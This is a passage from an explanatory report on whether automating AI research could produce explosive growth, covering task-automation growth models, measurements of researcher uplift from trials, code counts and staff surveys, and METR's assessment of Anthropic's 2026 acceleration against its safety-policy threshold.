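| 0.5 | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 0.61 | 37-fold | 367-fold |

The last column follows from a general formula. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and L people do the rest, research effort can't exceed

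L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

A single jump in α therefore speeds up research only for a while, as any one-off jump in labour does when the loop is open. Steady automation has a lasting effect. If AI takes over a constant fraction x of the remaining tasks each year, a fixed staff concentrates on ever fewer tasks, and once AI labour is plentiful,

growth rate of A = r × x/(1−σ)

With r = 1, σ = 0.5 and x = 5% a year, technology grows by 10% a year without any new staff. Aghion and colleagues find that explosive growth requires AI to take over every task if σ is below 1, but that a large enough share of tasks is sufficient if σ equals 1.

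### Capability and efficiency

Aghion and colleagues choose the pace of automation from outside the model. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* makes it depend on AI progress, through two equations:

human-only share of tasks = A^(−μ)

AI labour X = c × Z × A^η

Z is the fixed computing power that runs AI researchers, and c is a constant. Each doubling of A divides the human-only share by 2^μ and multiplies AI labour by 2^η. Tadepalli calls the share of tasks that AI can do its capability, and the output per unit of compute on those tasks its efficiency, so doing the same task better counts as efficiency. The rest of the model is Jones's law, with the combined research effort of people and AI in place of L.

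The next table shows research effort relative to people working alone, at σ = 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses. AI labour is in multiples of the human staff.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 | AI labour 100 | AI labour 1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 207 | 367 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 959 | 134,000 |

When AI can do half the tasks, a hundredfold increase in AI labour raises research effort by only about a third. When AI labour is ten times the human staff, automating 99% of tasks instead of 90% does not increase research effort, because the same AI labour has to cover more tasks.

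An explosion therefore requires both

- efficiency returns: λη/β > 1
- capability returns: λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

The efficiency condition is the r = 1 threshold, with A measured by the AI labour it supplies. Without efficiency gains, the number of AI researchers stays fixed and growth slows. The capability condition prevents the Baumol effect, in which the slowly improving parts of an economy take up a growing share of its costs and eventually limit its growth. The condition requires the human-only tasks to shrink fast enough that they don't limit research in the same way.

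The smaller of the two returns determines long-run growth. The model does not require full automation first, because faster progress also speeds up automation. If both conditions hold, the human-only share reaches zero only at the asymptote.

### Tadepalli's calibration

For the efficiency returns, Tadepalli divides efficiency growth of 0.92 a year by research-labour growth of 0.86, which gives 1.07.

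Nobody has a complete record of which research tasks AI can do, so Tadepalli infers the capability returns from METR's time horizons. The method assumes that an AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. It also assumes a Pareto tail, in which the share of work hours in tasks longer than T falls as T^(−k). With k = 1.31, each doubling of the horizon removes 60% of the remaining human-only work. The horizon doubled every 131 days from 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to larger training runs. By these figures, software progress alone shrinks the human-only share by about 69% a year.

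To account for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew the inputs 200,000 times from ranges based on published evidence.

| | Central estimate | Median draw | 95% interval | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

An explosion occurs in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, since the draws come from ranges chosen to span noisy historical data. The assumption that most inputs vary independently matters little, because 56% of draws pass one condition and 85% pass the other, so the share passing both must be between 41% and 56%.

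The growth rate of efficiency is the largest source of uncertainty. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, whereas knowing the other five inputs together would remove 24%. An explosion occurs in 85% of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency growth and in none of the slowest fifth.

The central value of 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to the estimate closest to the quantity used in the model, 1.17 a year. It is based on the falling price of running open-weight models at a fixed score on science questions, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Estimates from language-model training (0.99), image recognition (0.92) and the part of training progress that does not depend on scale (0.09) share the other half. With equal weights, the average would be 0.79 and the efficiency returns would be 0.92. With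 the price data alone, the returns would be 1.36. Whether the central estimate falls above or below the threshold therefore depends on the weights.

Even if 1.07 is right, the acceleration would be hard to see. In the long run, each doubling of cumulative research would raise the growth rate by about 5%, so the growth rate would double only after 14 such doublings.

### How secure the capability estimate is

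The capability returns look well above 1, but they depend on a small sample of long tasks. Tadepalli fitted the tail to 15 tasks that take people more than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, and METR had human timings for only five of the 31 tasks it classed as taking eight hours or more. Missing long tasks make the tail look thinner than it is, which exaggerates how much work each doubling of the horizon automates. Starting the fit at one hour instead of four lowers k to 0.52, so each doubling automates only 30% of the remaining work.

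Another dataset, GDPval, covers 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations and gives an index of 1.34. Tadepalli notes that this index counts tasks rather than hours, so its closeness to the 1.31 does not confirm that figure. In an exact Pareto distribution, the index for hours is 1 lower than the index for tasks, so GDPval corresponds to a k of about 0.34. With the other inputs unchanged, the capability returns would be 0.90, below the threshold. Most GDPval occupations have little to do with AI research, so 0.34 is not a better estimate of k. It still weakens Tadepalli's conclusion that efficiency is the likely bottleneck, a conclusion that holds in 80% of the draws.

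METR also assembled its tasks to test AI systems, so their mix of short and long tasks may differ from a research laboratory's. Task length is also an imperfect guide to what AI can do, because choosing which experiment to run may take a researcher ten minutes and still be harder to automate than a day of programming. METR's tasks involve few such choices, so the horizon could exceed the length of nearly every research task while people still had to make the important judgements.

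Other simplifications could push the result either way. The model leaves out experiment compute. It also treats AI that chooses research directions better than any person as merely more efficient at that task, so it can't represent an explosion driven by superhuman judgement. Tadepalli considers the model unsuitable for studying fully automated research because it assumes that some work always requires humans.

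Cunningham and colleagues avoid the task-length assumptions by asking how much each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises the productivity of AI research. In their model, acceleration can sustain itself only if each point adds at least 15%. Their rough estimate, based on reported gains among AI engineers, is that each point has added about 9% since the launch of coding agents, and that this figure is rising. If human tasks became the limit, the percentage should start to fall even as AI kept improving.

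### Software and hardware together

Progress in software can also speed up research on other technologies, which may in turn help software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) models these links as an innovation network. Software and hardware form such a network because AI can help design chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues build on this theory, measuring each feedback loop by multiplying the percentage responses along it and then adding the results for all the loops.

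A simple case shows why the network matters. Suppose AI does a share f of the research on both technologies, σ equals 1, and the human staff and the number of chips stay fixed, although better chips replace old ones. Jones's law then gives explosive growth if

f × (r for software + r for hardware) > 1

With an r of 1.2 for software and 5 for hardware, AI would have to do only 16% of the research to reach the threshold, compared with 83% for software alone. This low threshold depends on σ being 1. If σ is below 1, human tasks eventually limit the pace whenever the automated share, f, is fixed below 100%.

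Even past the threshold, progress can slow for years before it speeds up. Suppose AI does 20% of the research, λ is 1, software efficiency initially doubles every 7.6 months and chips improve by 35% a year. Software progress slows for nearly 13 years, until a doubling takes about three years, because AI's contribution is too small to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Chips keep improving faster in the meantime, which eventually makes software progress speed up too. The asymptote comes after about 39 years. Davidson and colleagues likewise find that the effects of automating research may start slowly and then compound.

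Their calibration also shows how uncertain the inputs are. Tadepalli says it implies that the number of software researchers grows by 110% a year, but the headcount data they report show growth of about 140%. Using the 110% figure would raise Tadepalli's efficiency returns from 1.07 to 1.24.

### Weak links in the wider economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give the most cautious reading of partial automation. They call essential tasks that improve slowly "weak links", and set σ at 0.3, which makes it hard for other tasks to substitute for them. If a third of the US economy became infinitely productive and nothing else changed, output would rise by only 18%.

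Jones and Tonetti also estimate that machines had taken over about a third of the tasks in US private business by 1950 and 81% by 2023. If that share had stayed at its 1950 level while the machines kept improving, at least 87% of the growth in productivity would have disappeared. Better machines helped mainly because companies used them for more tasks. However, these estimates depend on an AI model's list of the tasks and its dates for when machines took them over. If automation was only half as fast as those dates imply, the estimate of how much faster machines improved than people drops from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1.

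In the model of future growth, automation speeds up research and research speeds up automation. The model has three cases: machines take over every task at a finite date, people always keep 3% of the tasks, or the human share shrinks toward zero without reaching it. If AI continues the historical pattern of private business, the three paths are "indistinguishable for the next 75 years". Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. Later, growth explodes in the first case and falls to about 0.5% a year in the second.

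If the whole economy instead improves as fast as the computer industry has, growth rises from 4.2% a year to over 6% by 2030 and almost 10% by 2040. Even then, income doesn't become infinite until around 2060, 40 years after the model's starting date of 2020, and it never does if some tasks always need people.

Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the feedback loop in one number, which has to exceed 1 for growth to explode:

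Φ ≈ (yearly improvement of people at their tasks + x/(1−σ)) ÷ growth rate of output

Here x is again the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Φ is about 1 when x is 1.7%, the rate for private business, and about 2 when x is 4%, the rate for computers. The dates don't apply to an AI company, because it can copy a new system to all its chips within days, whereas an economy has to build machines and factories. But the dependence on x is the same as in the research models.

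### How fast the human-only share shrinks

A slow start is weak evidence against an explosion. If AI labour is plentiful and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, AI can raise research effort at most 2.7-fold when it can do half the tasks, 27-fold when it can do 90%, and 720-fold when it can do 99%. A laboratory that has automated half its research and doubled its pace is therefore consistent with these models whether or not they predict an explosion.

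How quickly the human-only share shrinks is more informative. If human tasks set the pace and the staff is fixed, growth is exponential when x is constant, accelerates when x rises and slows when x falls. Rearranging Tadepalli's capability condition also gives the longest time the share can take to halve if an explosion is to remain possible. The last column allows for the part of automation that comes from larger training runs, which would stop if compute stayed fixed.

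| σ | Longest halving time, if software causes all the shrinkage | Longest halving time, if software causes 46% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7 months | 4.4 months |
| 0.3 | 13.8 months | 6.4 months |
| 0.61 | 24.8 months | 11.4 months |

These limits assume that research labour grows by 0.86 a year, as in Tadepalli's calibration. A halving time of more than 25 months would count against an explosion at every σ in the table. We could conclude little from a halving time of eight months without a measurement of σ.

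Measuring the share of research that is automated requires a fixed list of tasks, weighted by the hours each would take people without AI. Actual working hours would mislead, because researchers spend their whole day on whatever tasks are left. Spending can also mislead. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over nearly all tasks, but their share of income levels off at about a third because the few human tasks become so expensive. Tadepalli reports that Anthropic has sorted its model development work into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each, but has published only aggregate shares.

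Such a record could also show early that some tasks will resist automation. Suppose the human-only share of tasks is 50% today. If AI automates half of the remaining human-only tasks each year, the share falls to 25%, 12.5% and 6.3%. If people will always have to do 5% of all tasks and AI automates half of the other human-only tasks each year, the share falls to 27.5%, 16.3% and 10.6%. In this second case, AI automates 45% of the remaining human-only tasks in the first year, 41% in the second and 35% in the third. With σ = 0.3 and plentiful AI labour, research effort would still grow by more than 80% in that third year, so the slowdown in automation would be visible while research was still growing rapidly.

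## Measuring how much AI speeds up researchers

The feedback loop works only if AI tools raise researchers' output and better tools raise it further. A record of the tasks that AI has taken over does not show how much more research gets done. Published figures range from a 19% slowdown in one trial to a 13-fold time saving for one person in a later study. They cover different people and AI models, and many also measure different quantities.

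### From faster tasks to faster progress

Task speed-up is how much faster a person finishes a particular task with AI. Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies that person's useful output over the whole job. The speed-up of AI progress is how much faster AI systems improve as a result.

Suppose a researcher spends half of an eight-hour day coding, and AI makes coding four times as fast. If the researcher needs no more code than before, the day's work takes five hours, an uplift of 1.6. If the researcher still codes for four hours, the day's output would have taken 20 hours without AI. METR (2026) uses this case to show how a fourfold speedup on half the day becomes a 2.5-fold gain overall. But that figure is right only if the extra code is worth as much as the code the researcher would have written without AI. If coding and other work combine in a Cobb-Douglas function with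 equal weights, each extra line of code is worth less than the last, and the uplift is 4^0.5 = 2.

Experiments and larger training runs reduce the effect further. With experiment compute fixed and the labour exponent of 0.55 from Redwood Research, an uplift of 2 makes software research 1.46 times as fast. Redwood Research attributes about two thirds of AI progress to software and the rest to larger training runs. AI progress as a whole then speeds up by

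⅔ × 1.46 + ⅓ = 1.31

The fourfold task speed-up translates into a 31% speed-up of AI progress. The result would be 15% with a labour exponent of 0.3 and 42% with an exponent of 0.7. The table applies the central exponent to other values.

| Researcher uplift | Pace of software research | Pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.16 | 1.10 |
| 1.55 | 1.27 | 1.18 |
| 2.5 | 1.66 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 2.14 | 1.76 |
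| 5.3 | 2.50 | 2.00 |

Redwood Research's guess for Anthropic's AI uplift in April 2026 was 1.55, with low confidence. It defines uplift as how many times as fast the staff would have to work, without AI, for the company to be equally well off. Having AI do 90% of the work is far less useful than a tenfold uplift, because people may still need most of their time for the other 10%.

The overall pace can also change for reasons unrelated to uplift, such as a larger supply of chips. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as reported by AP (2026), found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, but uplift may not account for all of that increase.

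### METR's first trial

The best early evidence on task speed-up came from a randomised trial between February and June 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who maintain large open-source projects and had worked on them for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When allowed AI, most programmers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

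Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast that AI would reduce the time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts 38%.

Screen recordings and interviews suggested several causes of the slowdown. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and often had to make major changes to the code they kept. They already knew their projects well, so AI had less to offer them. The projects also averaged over a million lines of code and had many unwritten conventions. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI may already have been helping at the time of the study.

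The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, since both the models and the ways people use them have changed. The gap between the developers' estimated and measured speeds is still useful. They thought they were working 1.25 times as fast as without AI, but the measured figure was 0.84, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

### Why METR changed the design

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut completion times by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. The confidence interval runs from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the returning developers and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new ones, so neither result rules out zero effect.

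These figures probably understate the gain, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to risk doing them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to refuse.

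Leaving out a small share of the work can change the result considerably. Suppose AI saves 4% of the time on the tasks a developer submits but would save 90% on the fifth of their work that they withhold. The true saving is then 21%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found some support for this kind of bias among submitted tasks. AI saved about 6% of the time overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected a large benefit. Developers could therefore partly predict the savings, and the tasks they withheld probably had above-average savings.

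Timing the work had also become harder. Developers using several AI agents often did something else while an agent worked, so they struggled to say how long a single task had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial has become unreliable.

METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, trials in which everyone does the same fixed tasks, and trials in which each developer uses AI for everything or for nothing. The last design would stop developers from withholding individual tasks. However, it would need more participants to detect an effect of the same size, and even more developers might refuse to take part.

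METR also estimated time savings from records of ordinary work, using 5,305 sessions that seven of its staff held with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long each result would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold, depending on the person. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on uplift because people use the agent where they expect it to help, the model usually estimated longer times than people did, and some of the work would not have been worth doing by hand. In a small sample from one staff member, work that was not worth doing by hand made up 47% of the estimated time.

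### Counting code

AI companies can measure how much code their engineers produce without having to find engineers willing to work without AI. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the average Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

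The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of uplift. Redwood Research guessed that even a 90% share would less than double engineers' productivity, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value. The share also cannot exceed 100%, so it must level off even if uplift keeps rising.

The volume of code has no such upper limit, but it can rise without any gain in useful output. In METR's first trial, developers wrote 47% more lines for work of the same forecast length when they could use AI. They also took 19% longer to finish that work, so they were slower even though they wrote roughly 24% more code per hour. Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

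In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to infer researcher uplift from this figure. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions. Suppose that researchers spent a fraction b of their time coding before AI, that AI speeds up only coding, and that code output rises M-fold. With a Cobb-Douglas function,

uplift = M^b

With b = 0.5 and M = 8, uplift is 2.83. Kwa then varied σ, the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work.

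| σ | Coding speed-up needed for eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

Uplift hardly changes with how easily code can replace other work, because two effects nearly cancel. If code is a poor substitute, researchers shift their time away from coding, so they can produce eight times as much code only if AI has made coding extremely fast, which frees many hours for everything else. If code is a good substitute, they spend more of the day coding, and a much smaller speed-up produces the same amount of code.

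The result depends heavily on b, which Kwa set to 0.5, roughly the median of the values people told him were reasonable. At b = 0.3 the Cobb-Douglas uplift is 1.9, and at b = 0.7 it is 4.3. Anthropic could narrow this range by publishing how its researchers divided their time before AI.

Kwa also estimates that uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. If AI also needs 1.83 times as many lines for the same function, a rough estimate from METR's first trial, the range becomes 1.8 to 2.1. Uplift could be lower still if researchers write code for fun or build tools that hardly help their research. But a 1.3-fold speed-up of everything except coding would raise the central figure from 2.83 to 3.2. Weighing these effects, Kwa settles on about 2.5.

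An uplift of 2.83 would make software research about 1.77 times as fast under Redwood Research's formula. This is consistent with Anthropic's position in August 2026 that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, as reported in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

### Delegated work and agent hours

Anthropic also tracks how much of its research and development AI completes with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. This measure suits the automation models better than a count of lines of code, because it covers whole pieces of work and leaves out code that people had to direct step by step.

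The share of work not delegated to AI fell from 99% to 74% in five months. At that rate, it would halve about every 12 months. In Tadepalli's model with σ = 0.3, an explosion requires halving within 13.8 months if software progress causes all the automation, but within 6.4 months if it causes only 46%. The observed pace meets the first threshold but not the second, though the comparison is loose because AI already helps with much of the remaining 74%. The mix of work may also have changed. If staff gave AI many small jobs that nobody would have done before, the delegated share would rise even if people still did all their old work themselves.

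Counting the hours that agents work has a similar weakness. It measures effort rather than results, so an agent that spends all night on a failed approach adds to the total. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work by mid-August 2026. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours than people.

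OpenAI's researchers were also running more experiments per person than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. This is better evidence of output, but the company's computing power grew substantially over the same period, which could explain much of the rise. People still had to step in at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures.

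### Asking the staff

Surveys can cover the whole job, including work that doesn't show up in a codebase. In an earlier survey by Anthropic, employees reported a 50% productivity boost and said they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work that Claude helped with. In March 2026 the company polled 130 research staff about Claude Mythos Preview, and the median respondent reported about four times as much output as without AI. Anthropic asked about projects that people would have worked on anyway, which should exclude some low-value extra work, but it still thinks the true uplift was lower.

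METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 to test how much the wording of a question affects the answers. When asked how much faster AI made their tasks, the median respondent said 3 times. Three questions about the value of their work gave medians between 1.4 and 2 times. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys think about speed and count tasks they took on only because AI made them quick and easy. METR's own staff, who know the results of the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

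Even answers to the questions about value may be inflated. Seven respondents gave at least two value estimates of tenfold or more. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and is confident that both overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the sample may also overrepresent enthusiasts. If respondents overestimated by the same factor as the developers in the 2025 trial, a reported uplift of 2 would correspond to a true uplift of about 1.3. Nobody knows whether that factor applies to more experienced users of better tools.

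In May 2026, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* also criticised a different Anthropic survey, which the company had used as its main evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research. The survey asked 16 people whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR objected that the lowest available answer, a probability below 50%, could mean anything from 0% to 49%. The survey's opening told staff that it was a main input in deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and the label above the key question referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see". METR thinks this framing may have led staff to understate what the model could do. Anthropic then followed up only with the five people whose first answers implied a higher risk. According to METR, it counted one of them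 as a "no" even though that person had never directly answered the question. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research, but had to rely on other evidence.

The surveys probably overstate how much AI speeds up researchers, because respondents tend to give it too much credit. METR's trials probably understate the speedup, because a trial that requires people to work without AI loses the tasks on which AI helps most. The actual speedup in early 2026 was probably between the trial's savings of a few percent and the fourfold estimate from Anthropic's staff.

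### Results that would count against the loop

The feedback loop requires uplift to keep rising as models improve. A single high measurement doesn't show that this is happening, because a tool that tripled everyone's output but never improved would raise the growth rate only once. If uplift stayed flat through several generations of clearly better models, that would be evidence against the loop, provided the measurement method and the kind of work stayed the same.

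| Measure | Result that would count against the loop | What could produce that result anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | time savings stay the same with each new generation of models | developers withhold the tasks that AI speeds up most |
| Code per engineer | code volume keeps rising, but engineers complete no more useful improvements | improvements are getting harder to find |
| Work done with only high-level supervision | the share levels off well below 100% while models improve | the company restricts what agents may do |
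| Agent hours | hours multiply, but researchers get no more usable results | a shortage of experiment compute |
| Staff surveys | answers about value stay flat under better models | staff forget how slow the work was without AI |

Uplift can also rise too little to sustain acceleration. Under Jones's law, with a fixed human staff and no shortage of experiment compute, progress keeps accelerating only if each doubling of software efficiency multiplies uplift by more than 2^(1/r). That is a rise of more than about 70% if r is 1.3, or 44% if r is 1.9.

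METR's respondents estimated their uplift at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026. If software efficiency tripled in that year, as it did on average each year after 2022, uplift rose by about 31% per doubling of efficiency, well short of either threshold. Code per person at Anthropic rose from 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025 to eight times in the second quarter of 2026. Under Kwa's square-root formula, uplift therefore rose from 1.6 to 2.8 in six months. Assuming the same efficiency growth, that is about 108% per doubling, above both thresholds.

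The second calculation would not change if all code were longer by a constant factor, because the factor cancels out, but a growing share of low-value code would inflate the result. The survey calculation depends on people remembering in 2026 how much AI had helped them a year earlier. Both calculations also attribute the entire rise in uplift to software, although larger training runs improved the models too. That contribution would stop if hardware were fixed.

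## The 2026 acceleration at Anthropic and its causes

METR's assessment of 5 November 2026 is the most direct test of the feedback loop so far. METR examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any change came from AI. Developer trials and staff surveys study individual researchers, so estimating the pace of AI progress from their results requires several assumptions.

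A METR team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff was at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no money from Anthropic but had free use of the company's models, mostly for data analysis. The evaluators saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

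Anthropic could decline requests and remove any non-public information from the published text. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it did so because this material could help other developers speed up. METR also disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

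### How much faster

METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Its main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025 relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main AECI analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
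| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty in the main figure. As Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of models and the assumed distribution of task difficulty. Under alternative distributions, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

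METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise and mean that 1.4 is closer to the truth. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case including them hides part of a real acceleration at Anthropic.

All the published estimates are above 1, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size. METR's overall judgement also relied on the redacted evidence, and its team was not unanimous. The judgement applies only to well-specified tasks, which a computer or an AI model can grade.

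### What METR credits for the change

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and a rough calculation supports this. If larger training runs account for a third of AI progress, as Redwood Research estimates, their contribution would have to quadruple to double the overall pace by itself. A company whose training compute had been growing fourfold a year would then need to increase it 256-fold (4⁴) in one year. Anthropic's total spending on compute has been rising about fourfold a year.

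But the published finding concerns training compute. Extra compute for experiments could also have sped up software research, and Tadepalli argues that this compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration.

METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. METR had no decisive evidence for this share, and EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

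METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in the late-2025 acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the details. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) proposes one possible cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments that now includes a reply to METR. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their pace of improvement also roughly doubled. In the reply, nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning may have caused both speed-ups.

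This explanation fits the smaller acceleration that METR found when it included all developers, because the other developers had already sped up. The timing fits less well. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before the break, although it may not have scaled up reinforcement learning until later. AECI can't be used to determine whether the explanation is correct, because it covers tasks that a computer can grade, which are the tasks where reinforcement learning helps most.

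The two accounts are compatible. Reinforcement learning could have started the acceleration and AI assistance could have kept it going, which is close to METR's view. Outsiders can't tell how much AI assistance contributed without the redacted evidence.

METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop further acceleration in the next 12 months. It also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this could change soon. So far, the acceleration comes mainly from people working with AI, and the closed loop in the growth models remains untested.

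### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can confirm some of the benchmark results. The late-2025 break appears in ordinary ECI, which uses only released models. METR's graph also includes unreleased models under code names. In a separate evaluation, METR (2026) identified one of them, "Model 3 Early", as a snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. dprkay (2026) notes in *dprkay's Shortform* that this snapshot and another internal model share dates with released models and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points. At the recent pace of 29 points a year, that is about three weeks of progress.

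| Step in METR's argument | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's released models have improved faster since late 2025 | yes, with public benchmark scores |
| Unreleased models continue the faster trend | partly, once Anthropic releases them or close relatives |
| Faster growth in training compute is not the cause | roughly, from estimates of Anthropic's spending |
| AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration | no |
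| No bottleneck is in sight for the next year | no, although the next year's progress will test it |

Outsiders can verify the acceleration much more easily than its cause. The cause matters more for testing a feedback-loop model, because hiring or a new training method could double the pace of progress without any feedback from AI.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version in force since July 2026. To meet the threshold, overall progress must be observed or expected by Anthropic to reach twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The change must also be plausibly attributable to AI automating the work, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

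In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration.

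METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But it finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, and says the public report understated the acceleration overall. The dispute over 1.97 is less important than it seems, because a margin of error as wide as METR's cannot distinguish 1.97 from 2.03, even though a policy with a fixed threshold treats them differently.

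In early November Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it said that Mythos 5.2 did not itself meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company said the next day that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this claim on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on its observations of current ones. The two statements don't conflict, because a company can expect a doubled pace before any one model has produced it.

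Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, had concluded from METR's report that Anthropic was already past the threshold. METR's figures put Anthropic close to the threshold but not clearly past it. The threshold compares progress with the fastest sustained earlier rate, whereas METR used the average from March 2024 to October 2025, a period that may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, it contributed a factor of 1.8, which is less than a doubling, but the threshold does not clearly require AI to account for the whole doubling.

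### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

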